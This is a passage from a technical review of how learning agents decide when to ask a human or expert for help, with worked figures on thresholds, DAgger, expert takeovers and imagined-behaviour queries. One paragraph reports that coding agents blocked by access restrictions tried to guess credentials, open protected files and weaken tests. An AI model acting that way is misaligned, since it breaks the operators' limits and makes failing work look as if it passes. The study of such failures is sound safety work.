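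| Suboptimal | Optimal | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Suboptimal | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Suboptimal | Suboptimal | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9% |

According to the paper's abstract, relaxing the two optimality assumptions improved the models' performance, and a later passage adds that relaxing both worked better than relaxing either one. The table supports the first claim for detection. With both assumptions relaxed, the estimated labels are more accurate than in the original setting and both F1 scores are higher, but the reward is 17.7, well below the original 44.9. The second claim holds only for the accuracy of the estimated labels. Relaxing only the demonstrator assumption gave higher F1 scores than relaxing both, and relaxing only the agent assumption gave three times the reward.

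The 53.9 in the third row also overstates the benefit of the blind-spot model. A poorly trained agent moves towards bad fruit less reliably, so it would lose less even if it never asked for help. This agent also asked for help at over half of all steps.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each request could change the ranking. The original setting earns 27.2 more than the one with both assumptions relaxed, but it asks for help at an extra 19.8% of steps. The two would be equal if the penalty for asking at every step of a run were about 137 units. That is more than twice the highest reward in the table, so the original setting probably remains better unless the judge's time is very expensive.

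### A threshold based on costs

Matching the threshold to the prior ignores how much harm an error does. Ramakrishnan and colleagues noted in 2018 that developers could move the threshold when errors cost more than requests, but left the calculation to later work. The calculation compares expected losses, as before with the large white vehicle. If the judge always answers correctly, the agent should ask when

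> probability of error > cost of asking / cost of an error

If asking for help has a loss of 1 unit and a mistake has a loss of 100, the threshold for asking is 0.01. If the judge is wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units, and the threshold rises to 0.03.

This rule uses the probability that the agent's action is harmful in the present encounter. The classifier instead predicts whether the observation is a blind spot, so the agent has to multiply the classifier's output by f, the share of encounters at a blind spot in which the action is harmful. For the large white vehicle, that gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which is twice the threshold.

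A threshold of 0.01 also requires accurate small probabilities, which a forest trained on oversampled data doesn't provide. If its odds are 19 times too high, it reports a true probability of 0.01 as 0.16. An agent that applied the threshold to this uncorrected score would ask for help whenever the true probability exceeded about 0.0005. Dividing the odds by 19 corrects for the oversampling, but not for errors in the estimated labels used to train the forest.

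Checking such small probabilities takes many labels. To tell whether observations scored at 1% are harmful 1% or 2% of the time, a judge would have to assess about 400 independent encounters with that score. With fewer labels, it is better to overestimate the probability of harm, because an unnecessary request for help wastes at most 1 unit, while failing to ask when help is needed can lose 99 units more than asking would.

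Another weakness of the rule is that it considers only one step at a time. In the row of six positions, the agent's first step towards the hazard is acceptable, so even a perfectly calibrated model would let the agent take it. But the step is risky because it leads to positions without labels, where the model may be wrong.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

One remedy is for the agent to ask for help whenever a situation is unlike any in which it has already had help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied this approach for irreversible errors in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The aim is to maximise the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An average would hide how the risk accumulates, since a 0.999 chance at every step averages 0.999 but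 leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

They assume "local generalization", which means that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a at input x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

> |μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

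If L is 0.1 and the nearest useful advice comes from an input 0.05 away, following that advice adds at most 0.005 to the risk.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action. For example, if there are 10,000 sections along a line of length 1, L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps, it gets no advice in at least nine tenths of the sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds a risk of only 0.000025 on average, but over the whole run the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000.

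The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm to propose an action, and takes that action if the mentor has recommended it at a nearby input. Otherwise, it asks the mentor for help. As the run gets longer, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero.

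In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor, in environments where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. They defend local generalization with the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the two spots would be dissimilar in a good representation.

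These guarantees give little indication of how soon an agent can stop asking for help. In the 2025 analysis of catastrophe avoidance, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks for help shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions of the input. With Catcher's three features, cutting the bound to a tenth takes 100 million times as many steps. This is a worst-case bound, so an agent in a less hostile environment may become independent much faster.

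The ambulance case violates the local generalization assumption, which requires the mentor's action to depend only on the input the agent receives. A van and an ambulance give the driving agent the same input, so the distance between them is zero. Once the mentor has kept driving behind a few vans, the agent treats every large white vehicle as familiar and stops asking for help.

The distance rule and the blind-spot model therefore cover different failures. The model can flag a familiar observation that could come from several real states, but it is unreliable where it has no labels. The distance rule makes the agent ask for help there, and it might have stopped the bird from climbing to heights that no demonstration had covered. An agent could use both and ask when either gives a warning, though neither group has tested the combination.

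### How well learned rules work

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand over control, using 19 simulated environments that include mazes, video games and robot manipulation. The agent masters its training tasks alone, then faces changed tasks in which it can hand control to an expert program. Each step under the expert's control carries a penalty, which the researchers vary from zero to the average reward per step.

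No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Handing over control at random, with a fixed probability, outperformed more sophisticated methods in several of them. In the two games, Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared their agent only with agents that always or never ask, not with one that asks at random. Comparing it with an agent that asked at a random 14% of steps in Flappy Bird would show how much of the improvement came from asking at the right moments.

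Danesh and colleagues also trained hand-over rules directly in the test conditions to see how well such rules could do. In 15 of the 19 environments, the rules did better when their inputs included the raw observation than when they used only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. An agent trained only to act alone apparently doesn't learn much about when it needs help, which fits the driving agent's confidence in front of an ambulance.

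They offer a way to set the threshold before an expert is available. The developer trains a deliberately weaker copy of the agent, uses the original as the expert, and keeps the threshold that works best for this pair. Choosing the threshold under the real test conditions instead brought little improvement in most environments. The method is less promising for blind spots caused by missing features, because the original agent can't recognise an ambulance either and so can't teach the copy to ask about one.

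Language-model agents have similar trouble. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, gives agents programming and database tasks in which some information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agents discover these problems only as they work. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, every frontier model achieved only a fraction of its performance with full information. Some were confident in wrong beliefs and did not notice any gap in their information. Others recognised their uncertainty but still made the error, or asked broad, imprecise questions.

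The benchmark scores agents by Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of questions that address a real obstacle and the share of obstacles that the agent asks about. Like the threshold in the two games, this score ignores how much harm each question and each missed obstacle does. Suppose a task has five obstacles. One agent asks ten questions, covers four obstacles and scores 0.53. Another asks two questions, covers two obstacles and scores 0.57. If a question does 1 unit of harm and a missed obstacle does 100, the first agent does 110 units of harm and the second does 302, so the worse agent gets the higher score.

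Asking for help seems to be trainable. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on Ask-F1 improved a 32-billion-parameter model's questions and its task success, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of task. If the reward penalised a missed obstacle more than a needless question, the same training would presumably produce an agent that asks more often.

Agents that don't ask for help may try to get round an obstacle instead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) covers coding agents that meet deliberate faults and access restrictions, and its 19,371 recorded runs include attempts to guess credentials, open protected files and weaken tests. It counts these attempts as failures of appropriate behaviour, whether or not they succeed. Such obstacles are easier to handle than an ambulance in one respect, because the agent can tell from a refused login that something is wrong.

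## Ways to cover the states that trajectories miss

If labels cover some states too thinly, a developer can reweight the labels. Each label's weight is the share of time the agent will spend in the state it came from, divided by the share of labels that come from that state. In the example below, most labels come from open roads, but the agent will often drive past a hospital entrance.

| State | Share of labels | Share of the agent's time | How often the agent's action is unacceptable | Weight |
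|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0.625 |
| Busy junction | 20% | 30% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Hospital entrance | 0% | 20% | 90% | undefined |

The agent's action is unacceptable 21% of the time overall. The unweighted labels give an estimate of 2%, and the weighted labels give 3.75% after the developer scales the weights to average 1. Most of the error remains because there are no labels from the hospital entrance to reweight.

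A few labels from the entrance would help only a little. If 1% of the labels came from the entrance and 79% from the open road, each entrance label would have a weight of 20, and the estimate would be right on average. But a batch of 100 labels would have a 37% chance of including none from the entrance, and would carry about as much information as 21 evenly weighted labels.

Reweighting also can't undo the effect of a driver's skill. In the earlier example, 1.1% of the skilful driver's labels for "large white vehicle close ahead" were "unacceptable", compared with 10% in the agent's own encounters. Giving that observation a higher weight scales all its labels equally, so the share stays at 1.1%. To correct the share, the developer would need separate weights for vans and ambulances, which the agent can't tell apart.

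### Passing warnings forward

Corrections provide no labels for the states just beyond the point where the judge steps in. Ramakrishnan and colleagues cover these states by predicting where the agent would have gone next. They use the correction data to estimate a transition model, which gives the probability that the agent observes o′ after taking action a at observation o. They then pass every "unacceptable" label a few steps forward along the predicted path. In the row of six positions, the label at position 5 would pass to position 6, which the judge never let the agent reach.

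To measure how much the gap matters, the researchers let the Catcher agent run without interruptions while the judge only labelled its actions. The resulting blind-spot model earned much more reward than one trained on ordinary corrections. In the real world, though, collecting labels this way would let every accident happen. Propagation achieved a similar reward using only corrections collected safely. In Flappy Bird, it brought the reward closer to that of an agent that always asks for help.

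Catcher suits this method well because the correction data show where a rejected move would have led. The judge stops the agent from moving under bad fruit but lets it move under good fruit, which looks the same to the agent and falls in the same way. In the row of positions, by contrast, the agent never steps from 5 to 6, so a transition model would have to infer the result from steps elsewhere.

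Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that propagation can mark safe states as dangerous, but accept a small amount of this because it makes the agent more cautious. In the driving example, the observation after an ambulance may be an empty junction. Passing the label forward would then mark empty junctions as dangerous, which is the same mistake that a late interruption causes. A propagated label is only a prediction, so it shouldn't count as proof of a blind spot. The researchers suggest that the label's strength could decay with each step. If it halved each time, it would be 0.5 after one step and 0.125 after three.

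The method also becomes harder to apply as observations become richer, because predicting the next camera image is much harder than predicting three coordinates. The researchers propose predicting a simpler representation of the scene instead.

### Adding corrections to demonstrations

A developer who already has demonstrations can ask the judge for a short session of corrections, which is meant to add states that the demonstrator avoids. The earlier mixture of perfect and imperfect demonstrations had a different purpose, which was to repair the estimated prior.

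Ramakrishnan and colleagues started with 250 labels from compared demonstrations in Catcher and added increasing numbers of corrections. The F1 score on labelled observations and the agent's reward both rose considerably compared with using demonstrations alone. In Flappy Bird, they started with 1,000 demonstration labels, and adding corrections again raised the reward.

The reward gain in Catcher doesn't show the effect of mixing alone, because the researchers also propagated the "unacceptable" labels from the corrections. The F1 score could have risen because corrections cover more dangerous states or because they contain no action-mismatch noise. The researchers attribute the rise to the absence of this noise, which makes the labels easier for Dawid–Skene to separate.

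Labels from different types of feedback need careful aggregation. Suppose "large white vehicle ahead" has 30 "unacceptable" labels out of 100 from comparing the agent's actions with demonstrations, and 1 out of 5 from corrections. When the labels are pooled, about 30% are "unacceptable", which is what a safe observation would get if the driver often differed harmlessly from the agent. A separate confusion matrix for each type of feedback would allow the single correction to identify the blind spot, provided that the judge is reliable.

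### Labelling the learner's own states

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, takes the training states from the learner's own runs and the correct actions from an expert. Ross and colleagues proposed it in 2011 to prevent small errors from compounding in imitation learning. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert states the right action for every state it visits.
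3. The learner adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains again on the whole set.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the version that does best in validation.

In step 2, the expert can also take control for a share β of the steps, chosen at random, and β shrinks each round. This keeps a poor early version from spending all its time in states that a better one would never visit.

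Let ε be the average error of the best single policy the learner could have chosen, measured over all the states collected. T and u are the task length and the cost of one wrong action, as in the earlier bound. If each round supplies unlimited data and the loss function is strongly convex, a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT is enough to produce a policy with

> J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

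With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the learner's extra cost is at most 5 plus the constant. Plain imitation with the same ε has a bound of 1,000, which guarantees nothing because 1,000 steps that each cost at most 1 can't total more than that. DAgger's guarantee also becomes useless if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, because u is then as large as T.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, on a track with no barriers, using steering labels from a human expert. A policy trained only on the expert's laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were nearly identical and included no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. A lap gives about 1,000 labels at five per second, so the 15 laps took roughly 50 minutes of driving.

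In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A learner trained on its runs often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert was never in that position and so never showed how to get free. DAgger collected labels for those positions, and the learner eventually got past the obstacles.

Better coverage doesn't let the driving agent tell ambulances from vans, so part of the error ε remains no matter how many rounds it trains. The labels could still train a blind-spot model, but only if a developer compares them with the agent's actions, which brings back action-mismatch noise. But the developer can compare the same labels with the actions of any later version of the agent, which isn't possible with a verdict on one version's action.

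On a real road, the main drawback is that the car carries out the learner's mistakes. The expert must also say how they would steer while the car follows a different path, so they can't feel the effect of their own steering. Letting the expert decide when to take over reduces both problems, but the data then consists of corrections again, with the same gaps and late interruptions.

The DAgger loop could also improve a blind-spot model. An agent that asks for help visits different states from one that acts alone, so a model trained only on the original agent's states may not work well for the agent it guides. The developer could run the agent with the model, collect new labels and retrain, though Ramakrishnan and colleagues train their model only once.

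### Expert takeovers in coding tasks

Training on an expert's runs causes similar problems for language-model agents. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* that the situations a coding agent (the "student") encounters differ more and more from those a stronger model (the "expert") encounters as a task goes on. The agent's own earlier messages are part of its input, so it can end up in an unfamiliar situation even if it hasn't changed any code.

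In one method, the student starts the task and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30, then continues to the end. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then found and fixed it. The researchers discard runs that fail the project's tests, repeat the same action three times in a row, or read files 20 or more times in a row. They train the student only on the expert's part of the remaining runs.

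This gives up DAgger's guarantee, because the expert's later turns lead to states the student might never reach. In return, the developer can check whether the expert's actions solved the task. Classic DAgger doesn't allow this check, because it collects the expert's actions one at a time without carrying them out.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Lauffer and colleagues report relative improvements over ordinary imitation of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model solved 40.0% of the problems. An earlier model of the same size solved 36.4% in their tests but 40.2% according to its makers, so differences in testing can be as large as the gap between the two models.

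*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. Control can switch between the student and a teacher model at any turn, and the teacher labels the resulting trajectories. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 27.3% on software tasks, ahead of published agents twice its size, and an 8-billion-parameter student scored 29.8%.

Both methods replace the human judge with a stronger model, which saves a lot of effort but requires that such a model exists. The stronger model may also share the student's blind spots, as the correlated errors of model panels suggest. Keeping only successful runs also makes blind spots harder to find, because it discards the cases where the student did damage that the expert couldn't repair.

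Random takeovers could, however, help locate a fault. If the expert rescues 80% of runs when it takes over at turn 10 but only 30% at turn 20, the student probably did something harmful in between. Nobody has to read the log, but this would take many runs of the same task.

### Choosing where and how to ask

A judge with limited time should label the states that would teach the agent most. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) choose both which states to ask about and which type of feedback to request. Their agent learns about its side effects from seven types of feedback, including approval, corrections, compared demonstrations, a choice between two actions, and the direction of a person's gaze.

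The agent first groups all states into clusters with similar features. After each round, it measures how far the judge's labels in each cluster differed from the agent's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Clusters with a higher average divergence get more of the next queries. If the averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the agent can query ten states, it picks six from the first cluster, three from the second and one from the third. Every cluster gets at least one query per round.

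The agent then picks the type of feedback f with the highest value of

> ψ(f) / (V_f × C(f)) + √(log t / n_f)

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person responds to such a request, C(f) is the effort it takes, t is the number of the current round, and n_f is how many times the agent has received this type of feedback. V_f is the divergence remaining between the judge's labels and the agent's predictions after the agent has learned from those labels. A low V_f means the feedback helped the agent to learn, according to an earlier version, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024). The second term favours types that the agent has rarely tried.

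Suppose that in round 8 the agent has received approval six times and corrections once.

| Type | ψ | C | V | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.59 | 1.71 |
| Corrections | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.44 | 2.07 |

The agent asks for corrections mainly because it has little experience with them. As it receives more corrections, the second term shrinks and effort matters more.

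V_f is an imperfect measure of how useful a type of feedback is. The agent starts by assuming that all its actions are safe, so feedback that produces only "acceptable" labels would seem very helpful because it would leave V_f close to 0. Demonstrations by someone who avoids every hazard could have this effect.

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated tasks: crossing a city without damaging grass, moving through a room without breaking vases, pushing a box past hazards, and crossing a road in the Atari game Freeway. They compared it with always choosing the easiest type of feedback, always choosing the type the person was most likely to give, choosing states at random, and an earlier method that estimates how rationally people give each type. The new method caused about as much harm as the best alternative, or less. In the city, its average route cost was 49.2, compared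 with 36.1 for an agent that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one that knew all the penalties in advance.

They also tested pairs of feedback types, and the order mattered. In the box task, compared demonstrations followed by corrections led to less harm with fewer queries. In the vase task, where some harm was unavoidable, the reverse order worked better. A developer would rarely know the best order beforehand, which is an argument for choosing adaptively.

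Coverage was easy in three of these tasks because the features used for clustering had only a few combinations. The city had three (concrete, dry grass, and grass with a puddle), so three clusters with at least one query each covered every kind of state. The agent could also observe the features that determined the harm. In the ambulance example, however, vans and ambulances would fall into the same cluster, and nothing would direct the agent's queries towards the ambulances.

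Three of the tasks used simulated feedback, while Freeway used recordings of human play and gaze. The method assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate, and that the agent knows how much effort each type takes and how likely the person is to respond.

### Judging behaviour that never happened

A judge can also label imagined behaviour, so feedback can cover dangerous states without the agent visiting them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that generates such behaviour. It first learns how the world responds to actions, using data from random exploration. It then constructs trajectories, and the judge labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. These labels train a reward model, which the agent uses to plan its actions.

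The method looks for trajectories that the reward model rates highest or lowest, trajectories on which several copies of the model disagree, and trajectories least like anything already labelled. A highly rated trajectory that the judge rejects exposes a mistake in the reward model that the agent would otherwise have exploited. The lowest-rated trajectories add examples of danger that ordinary trajectories rarely contain.

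If J is the score for one of these goals and p(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the world model, the method looks for the trajectory that maximises

> J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

A large λ keeps the trajectories realistic, and a small one allows stranger cases. The better setting depends on the task. In a car-racing game, the method did best when every step had to be possible according to the world model. In a navigation task, it had to be able to place the agent anywhere.

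In that navigation task, the agent started in one corner of a square during training and in the opposite corner, near a trap, during testing. Methods that labelled only real trajectories never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to favour unrestricted queries and used simulated judges. The result therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not how much it would help people with a realistic task.

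The danger may also move to an earlier stage, because random exploration can visit unsafe states. The researchers reply that one world model can serve many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace the exploration. But a world model trained on data without ambulances won't generate any, and one built on the agent's features would show the judge only a "large white vehicle". The judge might then answer that it depends on whether the vehicle is an ambulance. ReQueST can't record that answer, even though it would be more useful than either label because it identifies the missing feature.

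For a coding agent, an isolated copy of the project can replace a learned world model, and Lauffer and colleagues collect their runs in such copies. The agent's actions really change the code, but any damage stays in the copy as long as the isolation holds. This is harder to do for an agent that writes to customers or makes payments, because somebody has to simulate how other people would react.

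### Effort, risk and the world model

| Remedy | Human effort | Risk during collection | What it needs to know about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | No new labels | None | How often the agent will visit each state |
| Propagation | No more than for corrections | As for corrections | Where the agent's next few actions lead |
| Adding corrections | A short monitoring session | As for corrections, for a shorter time | Nothing |
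| DAgger with a human expert | An action for every state in the learner's runs | High outside a simulator | Nothing |
| Takeover by a stronger model | Little, if automatic tests exist | Low in an isolated copy | Enough to build the copy |
| Adaptive querying | Limited by a budget | Depends on the type of feedback | All states and their relevant features |
| Imagined behaviour | A label for every step | None while judging, but possibly some while learning the world model | How the world responds to actions, including dangerous ones |

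Most remedies that avoid danger depend on a model or copy of the world, so they fail where that model or copy is wrong. DAgger needs no such model because the learner enters the states itself. If an accurate, isolated copy exists, it is probably best to let the agent run in it without interruption, since this covers the states the agent itself reaches and harms nobody. On a road, corrections with cautious propagation seem a better starting point, supplemented by imagined cases for hazards the judge already knows about.

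Developers can also choose where to collect labels. If they know the city has a hospital, they can send the car and its safety driver there. They then have some labels from the hospital entrance, and reweighting can correct for the extra visits. If a place is too dangerous even with a safety driver, changing the surroundings may be better than collecting labels there.
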